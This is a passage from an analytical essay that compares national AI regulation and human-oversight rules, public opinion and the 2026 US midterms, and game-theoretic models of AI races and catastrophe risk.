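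China's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, covers loss of control over AI and its misuse for biological and chemical weapons. But the framework is guidance, and the government does not require developers to test for most of the risks it describes. On frontier AI, China therefore resembles the United States more than the phrase "state control" suggests.

China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, apply to chatbots that imitate a personality and form an emotional bond with the user, such as artificial girlfriends or companions. In the December 2025 draft, regulators proposed that a human employee take over the conversation if a user announced a plan for suicide or self-harm, and that the company contact a guardian or emergency contact. They also proposed that services remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and that any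 service with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users undergo a security assessment.

The takeover proposal would require a particular person to step in at a particular moment, which is an unusually literal form of human oversight. It also reflects the approach of Chinese regulators, who typically choose one kind of service, list the harms they expect from it and write detailed duties for the company. This can produce rules quickly, but a general-purpose model can cause harms that nobody listed.

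The regulator can check and stop a company, but Chinese citizens and independent researchers have few ways to check the regulator. The same rules would give people little protection if the state itself used AI to watch them, which the students at Tsinghua and Peking universities ranked as the top risk. The adoption targets of AI Plus may also discourage careful supervision, because a local official who has to show that AI is spreading will not want to report that a new system should be switched off.

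### Article 14 in practice

The EU has the most detailed duty of human oversight. Article 14 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including those that sort job applicants, mark exams, assess asylum claims or decide whether someone is creditworthy. The bank's loan program is therefore high-risk. Its developer has to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, and the bank has to assign this task to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The bank employee in charge must be able to:

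- understand what the program can and can't do, and notice if it behaves strangely, for example by suddenly rejecting everyone from one district
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer because a machine gave it
- interpret the score correctly
- ignore or reverse a decision
- stop the program safely, with a "stop" button or something similar

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people from a distance, such as face recognition. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

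Article 14 does not require a person to approve every loan, and it sets no minimum time for reviewing a case. A bank could train its employee well, give her the authority to reverse any decision and then send her 200 rejections an hour. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether that is still "effective" oversight, and the same question arises about an officer with four seconds to approve a strike.

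The EU has postponed its high-risk duties, so no authority can yet enforce Article 14 against the bank. Once the duty applies, national authorities can fine a company that violates it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Frontier models fall under another part of the Act. The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must also reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine developers who don't comply and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. Developers run the tests themselves and don't need permission to release a model, so the EU hasn't created a licence either. But of the three blocs, only the EU places a general legal duty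 on developers to test frontier models for dangerous abilities. The EU's threshold is also a tenth of the one in the FRONTIER Act.

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion covers private companies as well as ministries. A firm that sells face recognition to a city's police has to meet the Act's high-risk duties, but it can sell the same software to an army for purely military use without meeting them. If the army later passes the system on to the police, the Act applies. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, which explains much of the exclusion. As a result, the law with the most precise rules on human oversight does not cover weapons, where a mistake can't be reversed.

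### What each bloc wants from international rules

The Trump administration objects to international bodies partly because of the rules and standards they produce. In the Action Plan, its officials complained that too many of these bodies had promoted "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct, or had let Chinese companies influence standards for facial recognition and surveillance. They wanted American diplomats to use the bodies to promote innovation and American values and to "counter authoritarian influence", and did not propose leaving them. By September 2026 the administration's tone was cooler. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*.

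The administration favours strict cross-border rules on chips. It wants allies to adopt American export controls, and the Action Plan includes tariffs as a way to press those that don't. It also wants to use location features on advanced chips to check that they have not reached "countries of concern". It is thus ready to impose a worldwide system for tracking hardware, but it considers international safety rules a burden because they would bind American developers.

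The US prefers to spread standards by selling products. The government helps finance sales of American AI abroad through the American AI Exports Program, summarised in AGORA's *Executive Order on Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025). The Action Plan describes packages of hardware, models, software, applications and standards for countries "willing to join America's AI alliance". A country that buys the whole package will probably find it expensive to switch to Chinese technology later.

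China wants the United Nations to be "the main channel" for AI governance. Its 2025 action plan supports the UN's international scientific panel on AI and its global dialogue on governance. Premier Li Qiang also proposed a new organisation for AI cooperation the day the plan was published, according to CNBC's *China releases AI action plan days after the U.S* (2025). In July 2026, China released another action plan on international cooperation. Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) describes measures in eight areas, including data, computing power and open-source development.

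Much of this is help for poorer countries, which will find it more attractive than a debate about superintelligence. The help would also give China influence over them. China insists on "respecting national sovereignty", so it is not inviting the UN to judge how it treats its own citizens or developers.

China's 2025 plan encourages leading countries to build platforms for the "mutual recognition" of safety assessments, so that a model tested in one country would not need the same test in another. That would save developers work and might let rivals trust each other's results. But the countries would first have to agree on what counts as a safety assessment. If a certificate showed only that a Chinese chatbot avoids forbidden political content, a British laboratory would still not know whether the model can help make a nerve agent.

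The EU spreads its rules in a third way, by applying the AI Act to any developer that sells or offers its system in the EU, wherever the developer is based. An American or Chinese firm must therefore comply or stay out of the market. This approach requires no treaty, but it depends on the size of the European market and cannot reach a model that a foreign company uses only in its own country.

### Countries that don't expect to lead

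South Korea wants to become one of the world's top three AI powers. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI, in areas such as health care, hiring and lending, must provide for human supervision, and developers of the largest models must assess and reduce risks. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. As in the EU, AI used only for defence or national security is exempt.

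Japan passed an AI law in May 2025, aiming to become the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Under the law, companies should cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate harmful cases and give advice, but there are no penalties. A company that ignored the advice might damage its reputation, which may matter more in Japan than elsewhere, or might break an older law. Japan has been more active abroad. In 2023 it led the G7's Hiroshima Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.

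In November 2025, India's technology ministry published AI guidelines that include the principle "Innovation over Restraint", along with others on trust, fairness and putting people first. The ministry saw no need for a separate AI law at that stage because existing laws on data, consumers and crime already covered many harms. This leaves human oversight largely to companies, except where an existing regulator requires it.

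The British government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 uses the slogan "an AI maker, not an AI taker". Britain has no general AI law, but its AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, with the developers' consent, and has become one of the most experienced state bodies doing so. British officials can't stop the release of a new American model, but because of this testing they may know more about what it can do than European officials with stronger legal powers.

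The table compares all seven. For the United States it covers federal rules only.

| | Goal | Rival named | Oversight of developers and users | Who enforces it | International rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | "Global dominance" | "Adversaries", sometimes China | Voluntary tests and audits; rules for federal agencies' own use | Nobody for the voluntary part; FTC for deception | Against new bodies; for shared export controls |
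| China | AI throughout the economy; a "public good" abroad | No | Assessments and content rules for public services | Cyberspace Administration | UN as main channel |
| European Union | Trustworthy AI in a single market | No | Article 14 (postponed); tests of the most powerful models | National authorities and the Commission | Own rules bind foreign sellers |
| South Korea | A place in the top three | No | Human supervision of high-impact AI | Government ministry, with small fines | Host of the 2024 AI summit |
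| Japan | Easiest country for AI | No | Duty to cooperate, no penalties | Nobody; officials advise | G7 code of conduct |
| India | Wide adoption and growth | No | Guidelines | Existing regulators | Host of the 2026 AI summit |
| United Kingdom | "AI maker, not an AI taker" | No | Voluntary tests of frontier models | Existing regulators, for existing law | Host of the first AI safety summit, in 2023 |

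Fear of a rival doesn't appear to be the main cause of light AI rules. If it were, the countries with the least to gain from a race for first place should have the strictest rules, but Japan, India and Britain chose light ones. They hoped mainly for investment and wider use of AI, which a government can want without having a rival. South Korea, which is more ambitious, passed a binding law, and China supervises public chatbots closely while trying to lead in applications.

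Seven countries are too few to settle whether competition between blocs weakens oversight, and officials in Tokyo or Beijing may worry about falling behind without writing it down. Among the seven, only the US government has made the arms-race argument against regulation part of its official policy, and its order also relies on other arguments.

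## Whether public opinion shapes AI policy

Public opinion explains little of the difference in AI rules between countries. If attitudes drove rules, countries with worried publics would have stricter rules than countries with hopeful ones, but few countries fit that pattern. Opinion seems to matter more in narrower settings, such as when voters decide a single question themselves or when a scandal embarrasses a government.

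### The congruence test

The table lists public attitudes toward AI in each country alongside the AI rules that apply there. Support scores are national averages on Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-point question about whether AI requires regulation.

| | Public mood | Support for regulation | Rules | Does mood predict the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Worried | 5.40 | Light federal rules, stricter ones in some states | No |
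| United Kingdom | More negative than positive | 5.54 | No general AI law | No |
| European Union | Worried in Italy and Greece | 5.30 (Germany) | Detailed law, partly postponed | In part |
| China | Hopeful | 5.59 | Extensive rules for public services | No |
| South Korea | Few mainly worried | No figure | Binding law with small fines | No |
| India | Few mainly worried | 4.77 | Guidelines | Yes |

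The Economics Observatory, a British website on economic research, writes that public caution about AI has turned into regulation most clearly in the EU. It gives the claim one line and does not explain how that caution reached lawmakers. The EU's AI Act also covers member states whose publics differ in their attitudes toward AI.

Mood may be the wrong measure, since people who are hopeful about AI can also want regulation. Support for regulation fits the rules in China, where it is highest, and in India, where it is lowest. But Britain's score is almost the same as China's, and Americans want regulation slightly more than Germans do. All the scores are within about 0.8 points of each other, while the rules range from guidelines to fines of 3% of worldwide turnover. Such small differences in opinion can hardly explain that range, especially as Chinese respondents tended to give high ratings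 to everything.

Another test is to compare opinion and policy in one country over time. Americans have grown more worried about AI since 2021, yet in January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. His voluntary tests and the 2026 accord later moved policy in the public's direction, but concern had been growing for years by then, and the hacking abilities of new models were a more immediate reason to act. Germans and the French became more positive about AI between 2022 and 2025, and the EU then postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems. Opinion and policy moved in the same direction there, but one postponement could easily be a coincidence.

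### Regulation out of step with preferences

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that AI governance is "systematically misaligned with citizen demand". They combined the three features from their choice experiment (purpose, author and level) into eight models of regulation and estimated how often people would choose each. The most popular was international rules written by governments to put safety first, and the least popular was national rules written by technology firms to promote innovation.

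They liken the first model to the EU's AI Act and the second to current American policy. When the gaps for the three features are added up, the first model leads by about 18 points across all seven countries and by about 20 among Americans. So American policy is furthest from what people want, including Americans.

They find that China's policy matches the average preference across seven countries for government authority, but departs from the average preference for international rules and, to some extent, for safety. However, the Chinese government has no reason to satisfy people in other countries, such as Brazil. Chinese respondents favoured government rules at the national level and hardly distinguished between safety and innovation. Chinese policy fits Chinese opinion well on these three features, although voters there can't remove the government.

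### Whether elites explain the gap

Policy might diverge from public opinion because policymakers think differently from the public. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, the 1,632 well-educated, well-paid professionals put less weight on safety than the 6,446 people with none of those advantages. Respondents did not have to be policymakers, so this explanation assumes that officials resemble other successful people.

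Even if they do, that accounts for only part of American policy. The same professionals preferred governments to firms by 8.6 points more than the comparison group. Leaders who shared their views would write rules somewhat friendlier to innovation but would not leave most of the checking to companies. American graduates also want more regulation than people with less education. According to Stanford HAI, 46% of college graduates feared that federal regulation would not go far enough, compared with 34% of people with a high school education or less.

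AI experts are much more optimistic than the public about AI's effects on work and the economy. In a 2024 Pew survey that Stanford HAI reproduces, 73% of American AI researchers and practitioners expected AI to improve how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public. For the economy, 69% of experts and 21% of the public expected a benefit. Officials who take advice mainly from such experts will hear a much more optimistic forecast than voters would give them. This gap doesn't show that experts argue against rules, since someone can expect AI to improve work and still want inspectors to test it.

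### American state laws

The states have gone further than Congress. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Other state measures include Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 813 and AB 1405. An early version of SB 813 would have let California's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. AB 1405 would require auditors of AI systems to register with the state.

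The states that act on AI are not the ones where voters most want action, even though state politicians are closer to voters than a federal agency is. In the 2025 poll of all 50 states, people in Missouri who feared too little federal regulation outnumbered those who feared too much by 28 points. According to Stanford HAI's figures, the margin was 16 points in Illinois, 11 in California and only 5 in New York, one of the smallest in the country. The question concerned federal rules, and a New Yorker might want state rules instead. Still, party control looks like a better explanation than public opinion for which states act, because Democrats governed Illinois, California and New York, where the margins were small or middling.

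Legislators also learn little from public opinion about what a law should contain. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI, although polls commissioned by its supporters had found large majorities in favour. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill also written by Scott Wiener. Supporters of either bill could claim that it satisfied a public that wanted AI to be safe. Few voters have a view on who should register an AI auditor, so legislators, companies and campaigners settle such details among themselves.

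Public opinion has been more effective in protecting states' power to pass AI laws at all. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Economics Observatory describes a coalition against such efforts that ranged from Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, to the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren. Politicians that far apart rarely campaign together, which suggests that both expected their own supporters to approve.

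### The 2026 midterm elections

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to AI data centres helped shape key races. Two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

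Voters' opinions about AI did not necessarily decide how they voted in 2026. In CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), more than half of voters called data centres a major factor, but other issues mattered more. Most Republicans opposed having one built in their area but still voted Republican. A second CBS News analysis of the exit polls (2026) attributes the Democratic victory mainly to the cost of living and dissatisfaction with Trump.

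Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) gives AI a larger role. In its August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, people who opposed local data centres preferred the Democratic House candidate by 48% to 25%. The link between opposition and support for Democrats remained after adjusting for party, ideology and demographics. But one survey of voting intentions can't show that data centres changed anyone's vote.

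When voters could decide on data centres separately, they approved 40 of 41 ballot measures limiting construction, including an outright ban in Ohio. A Republican who disliked data centres could vote for the ban and for a Republican senator on the same day. In a congressional race, that voter had to weigh their opinion of AI against their views on inflation, immigration and Trump.

The measures are less informative about human oversight. When asked why they objected to data centres, 28% of the survey's respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills, while 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry. Banning a data centre can slow AI development, but it doesn't help anyone understand or stop a model that runs elsewhere.

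The campaign money was more directly about oversight. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, a central dispute between the AI groups was whether Congress should override state AI laws. The two main groups were networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections. The table's figures come from an NDTV Profit report published before the last races were called.

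| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Backers | Marc Andreessen and other technology investors | Anthropic's Dario Amodei and AI safety advocates |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate proves little, because many of its candidates had safe seats. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculates from federal records that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. If so, public opinion limited where the industry could usefully spend its money.

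The most expensive contest was the June primary in which Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, sought a seat in Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and he lost. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, which makes it harder to attribute his loss to the industry's money. The victory also lost Leading the Future a planned $25 million donation from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who withdrew it after protests from the company's employees.

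Some candidates accepted the industry's help and then disagreed with it on regulation. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who endorsed state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, both won seats in the House with Public First's help.

The new majority will find it hard to turn these victories into law. A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman said after the election, and Trump can veto it. The industry therefore needs far fewer allies to block a law than its critics need to pass one. Investigations are easier, because the majority's committees can demand documents and testimony without the president's signature. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that the Democratic senator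 Ed Markey joked that technology executives would have to plant forests to supply the paper for all the subpoenas.

### Parliament and governments in the EU

Europeans elect the members of the European Parliament, who negotiate laws with ministers from the national governments. Public concern about AI can reach Brussels through either group, but work on the AI Act began before most people had an opinion about chatbots. The European Commission consulted the public in 2020 and received 1,215 responses, about a third from individual citizens, though people who answer such consultations are hardly typical of the public. It proposed the law in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. The Commission had another reason to act, since 27 different national laws would have divided the single market.

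Parliament and the governments then disagreed over how strict the rules should be. In June 2023 Parliament called for a ban on live face recognition in public places and for binding duties on the developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots. The governments wanted exceptions for the police and largely got them. That November France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for foundation models in place of binding duties. France and Germany had promising developers of their own, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which objected to strict rules.

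Two years later, Germans were among the strongest supporters of safety over innovation in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey. If they already felt that way in 2023, their government was asking for weaker rules than they wanted, and the elected Parliament was closer to their view. The final law kept binding duties but reserved the strictest for the most powerful models. It therefore fits public opinion partly because one institution could resist another.

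### Complaints and stability in China

Chinese regulators usually publish draft AI rules and invite comments, as they did for generative AI in 2023 and for human-like chatbots in December 2025. They dropped or softened some of the 2023 draft's demands. But they don't normally publish the comments, so outsiders can't tell whether citizens, companies or other ministries prompted the changes.

Public complaints have a more visible effect. In September 2020 a Chinese magazine described how the algorithms of the delivery platforms Meituan and Ele.me set such short deadlines that riders ran red lights and rode against traffic. The article caused an outcry, and in 2022 new rules on recommendation algorithms required platforms to protect the pay and rest of workers they assign jobs to. Rules on face recognition also followed a widely publicized complaint. A law professor sued a Hangzhou wildlife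 park in 2019 for demanding his face scan, and the Supreme People's Court issued rules on the technology in 2021.

In both cases people were angry with companies rather than the state, so the government could side with them at little political cost.

The government's concern for stability also helps explain why AI has so many rules in a country where the public is hopeful about it. The strictest duties fall on services that can influence opinion or mobilise people. These duties reflect the government's concern for stability more than public worry about AI. The same concern could lead to stricter rules on automation if many people lost their jobs, even without an election or a poll.

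### Leaders, media and voters' priorities

Governments can also influence public opinion. American support for fast AI development rose when pollsters mentioned China, and leaders can repeat that message every day. Newspapers can influence the public too. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state-owned newspaper, published a commentary on an American poll in which 39% said AI did more harm than good and 9% said the reverse. Its writer argued that Washington was neglecting these fears while treating AI as a geopolitical contest, whereas China was working to spread AI through its economy. The commentary shows how state media present AI to readers, but not whether readers believe it.

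Opposition to data centres in the United States shows the limits of this influence. Trump strongly supported building them and said people who wanted to live in "squalor" should refuse one. Even so, 52% of Republicans in the August survey opposed having one in their community. People may follow their leaders on distant questions, such as a race with China, but rely on their own judgement about local ones, such as the water supply.

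Most AI oversight is fairly distant from people's daily lives. About a third of Americans could not say whether federal AI regulation would go too far or not far enough. Governments have more freedom when people hold weak opinions or care more about other issues, because they lose few votes by ignoring those opinions. Lobbyists, who care a great deal, then face little competition from the public.

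Researchers don't seem to have tested directly whether politicians respond to AI polls. Experiments on other subjects have had mixed results. In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed more than 10,000 people in New Mexico about a spending proposal and sent the local results to randomly chosen legislators. Those legislators were much more likely to vote as their constituents wished. In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Kalla and Porter (2021) offered 2,346 legislators a website showing local opinion on several issues. Only 11% looked at it, and those who did were no better at judging what their constituents thought.

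The difference may be that the New Mexico legislators received one figure on a vote they were about to take. A national poll showing that most Americans want "safe" AI is more like the website, because a member of Congress can agree that AI should be safe and still vote either way on an audit requirement.

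## Formal models of AI races and a laboratory test

Theorists can't observe how the same competitors would have acted without a rival, so they build formal models of hypothetical races. They specify what each competitor wants and knows, work out what each would do, and then change one assumption at a time. In most of these models, competitors take fewer precautions than they would if they decided together. Theorists disagree about whether fear of a disaster that would hit everyone can stop a race. The answer depends largely on whether one competitor's restraint makes the disaster less likely.

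### Two teams and a narrow lead

The best-known model is in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an Oxford University report that *AI and Society* published in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a certain capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If a team wins with s = 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

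A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. Once the leader has chosen s, the follower has two options:

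- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability s, so the follower expects (1 − e)s.
- It can undercut the leader. To make up the gap it needs a safety level just below s − D. It then wins, and expects almost s − D.

The follower therefore holds back only if s − D ≤ (1 − e)s. Rearranging gives es ≤ D, or s ≤ D/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses D/e, or 1 if D/e is larger than 1, which matches the formula in the report.

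With a lead of 0.2 and the maximum enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity is 0.4, the safety level rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. The follower could then win only with a safety level below 0.3, and letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the follower, so it gains nothing by lowering its safety level to win. If the leader chose a level of 0.6 instead, the follower could win with a level just under 0.4, which is better than the 0.36 it would get by letting the leader win.

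Neither team is reckless in this model. The leader would prefer full safety and gives it up only because the follower is close. The formula is also optimistic, because it assumes that the follower cuts safety no more than it has to. If the follower in the second case dropped all its precautions, the leader would have to lower its safety level to 0.2 to stay ahead.

By the same arithmetic, a binding rule can make the leader safer than the rule requires. Suppose a law forbids both teams to go below a safety level of 0.7. The follower would need a level below 0.7 to beat a leader at 0.9, so it can no longer undercut that leader. But no authority could impose such a law on both the United States and China.

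### More teams and more information

The full model assigns each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. The larger μ is, the more capability matters relative to skipping precautions. At μ = 1, the greatest possible advantage in capability adds as much speed as dropping every precaution. The table shows the chance of disaster in that case, calculated with Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

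| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, adding teams makes the race more dangerous, mainly because the best team is less likely to be far ahead. When capabilities are public, the average lead is a third of the maximum with two teams but only a sixth with five. The one exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. Extra teams then reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats many others.

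Information also makes the race more dangerous. Teams that don't know their own or their rivals' strength all choose the same moderate level of safety. A team that knows it is weak will take more risk, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut its precautions to stay in front. This seems to favor secrecy, but Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can get in the way of building trust. The teams in their model also choose only once, so they can't use what they learn to reward a cautious rival.

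With two teams, maximum enmity and public capabilities, raising μ from 1 to 5 cuts the chance of disaster from 67% to 19%. In the model's terms, Abiri's dispute with the arms-race argument is about the size of μ. If he is right that rules hardly slow developers down, μ is high, and even bitter rivals have little reason to drop the rules.

### Companies with budgets

In newer models, the competitors have a budget. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they work toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental work. In this model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed.

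Once the number of firms passes a certain threshold, they keep racing even though the expected value of AGI to them is negative. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a firm that stays out would suffer the catastrophe anyway, so it might as well try to win. This may be why some executives warn of disaster while investing billions. They could sincerely want a rule that applies to every firm and still refuse to stop alone.

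In an industry with few firms, giving each more resources can reduce the risk, because firms put some of them into safety. A general limit on computing power could therefore raise the risk in such an industry. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see more promise in having fewer competitors, credible commitments to go slowly, and a cautious public AI project.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models an AI race numerically. Three laboratories divide their computing power among serving customers, safety research and research on stronger models. The race starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

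| | Computing power for research on stronger models | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five laboratories racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The first row is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the reward for speed so that laboratories would choose 50%. The other rows follow from these choices. If the danger at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule reduces it to about 4%, which is a much smaller reduction than in the 75% case.

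The gap arises because a racing laboratory loses more by waiting. Under a common rule, all three laboratories arrive later together, so the only loss from a month's delay is a small one due to impatience. A racing laboratory that waits also loses ground to the others, and it counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. It therefore accepts a month's delay only if the delay removes 33 times as much danger as the common rule would require. It is less certain how much of the extra risk comes from the contest itself. Gan's estimate is 91% if the contest is the first cause removed from the model and 39% if it is the second.

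Restraint by one laboratory achieves little in this model. If one slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut the share of computing power they devote to research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction achieved when the rule binds all three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about promises of restraint, since firms in their model respond to a credible one by slowing down. In Gan's model, rivals may speed up slightly in response to a small concession if the prize for winning is small compared with what they would earn anyway.

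Safety work alone also leaves the risk high. When Gan raises the share that every laboratory devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the laboratories race harder and the risk falls only to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4%. The White House accord provides for audits but sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it lowers the risk without slowing the race.

A common rule on research does slow the race, and so does publishing every discovery immediately, which would leave nobody a lead to win. Both would be much harder to achieve between blocs. Gan's calculation leaves out foreign rivals, who would also read the published discoveries.

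### Whether a shared disaster deters anyone

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the risk of a catastrophe that ruins everybody makes no difference to whether players race. In its model, the loss counts equally whether a player waits or goes ahead, so it cancels out of the player's decision, however large it is.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each either pause work on superintelligence or race. It sets the value of a safe victory at 1 and the assumed risk of losing control by racing at 15%. The harm from losing control, C, can be much larger than 1.

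In the simplest case, two states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing, and a state that races alone always wins. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe victory and an expected payoff of 0.5. A state that races alone has an expected payoff of 0.85 − 0.15C. The table shows the results for two values of C.

| | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
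| C = 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.275 | −0.15 |
| C = 5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.325 | −0.75 |

At C = 1 this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both paused. At C = 5 it is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to pause if it expects the other to pause. The game switches from one to the other at about C = 2.3, when losing control is a little over twice as bad as a safe victory is good.

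A state whose rival is racing gains 0.425 by joining, at either value of C. Pausing alone would not prevent the disaster, so the cost of the disaster does not affect the state's choice. States can therefore have good reason not to start a race if the risk is severe enough, yet neither has reason to leave one unilaterally.

The full model allows for unequal states and for doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence. It has four possible outcomes:

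- Both states pause regardless of the other, because they fear catastrophe so much.
- Both race, typically because they are nearly level and fear losing more than catastrophe.
- Both would pause if they trusted each other, but will race if they don't.
- The leader pauses and the follower races, hoping to overtake it.

A moratorium serves a state's interest if the state thinks losing control would be bad enough compared with the prize for winning. A smaller advantage from winning makes the moratorium easier to sustain, as does some uncertainty about whether winning is possible.

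Roussel and colleagues believe that the perceived danger is rising, citing open letters and opinion polls. But C in the model is a government's estimate of the danger, and governments often depart from public opinion on AI. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that a pause both sides want could fail because neither can verify it. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and the paper has not been peer-reviewed.

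Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model an AI race that unfolds over time. Two firms can change their speed at any moment while safety knowledge grows at a steady rate. Once the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster could end both firms' profits.

If racing carries a low risk of disaster, both firms race. If the risk is high, mutual racing can't last, and a stable alternative is for both firms to develop AI only as fast as safety advances. In between, either pattern can last, as in a trust dilemma. For example, suppose profits would grow by 10% a year if both firms raced, and safety advances at half of full speed. Keeping pace with safety would reduce growth to 5%, so it pays only if racing carries a risk of disaster of at least about 5% a year.

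In this model, a large shared danger rules out racing because each firm can see whether its rival pauses and respond, and both have something to lose. Hidden progress weakens this restraint. A firm that can secretly improve its AI before release can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, which makes cheating more tempting. Armstrong and colleagues found that information made a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model could not watch each other and respond. When competitors can respond, openness about the models they use internally helps them hold back, although rival states have even stronger reasons than companies to conceal theirs.

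### Whether a secure lead buys safety

Aschenbrenner planned to build a lead over China and use part of it to work on safety. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes him dismissing an international safety treaty as "fanciful".

The models partly support him. In the two-team race, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the leader's safety level if enmity stays the same. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the leading firm builds a lead of a chosen size, then stops until safety or its rival catches up. Roussel and colleagues also find cases where the leader pauses but the follower does not. So a country with a large lead may well be able to act more cautiously.

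In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose under the assumptions used to justify it. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and put survival first. A state that expects its rival to gain such an advantage has reason to attack before that happens. Racing also makes developers more likely to lose control of the technology, and a government that succeeded would hold a power that could undermine liberal democracy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the superpowers face a trust dilemma and should cooperate.

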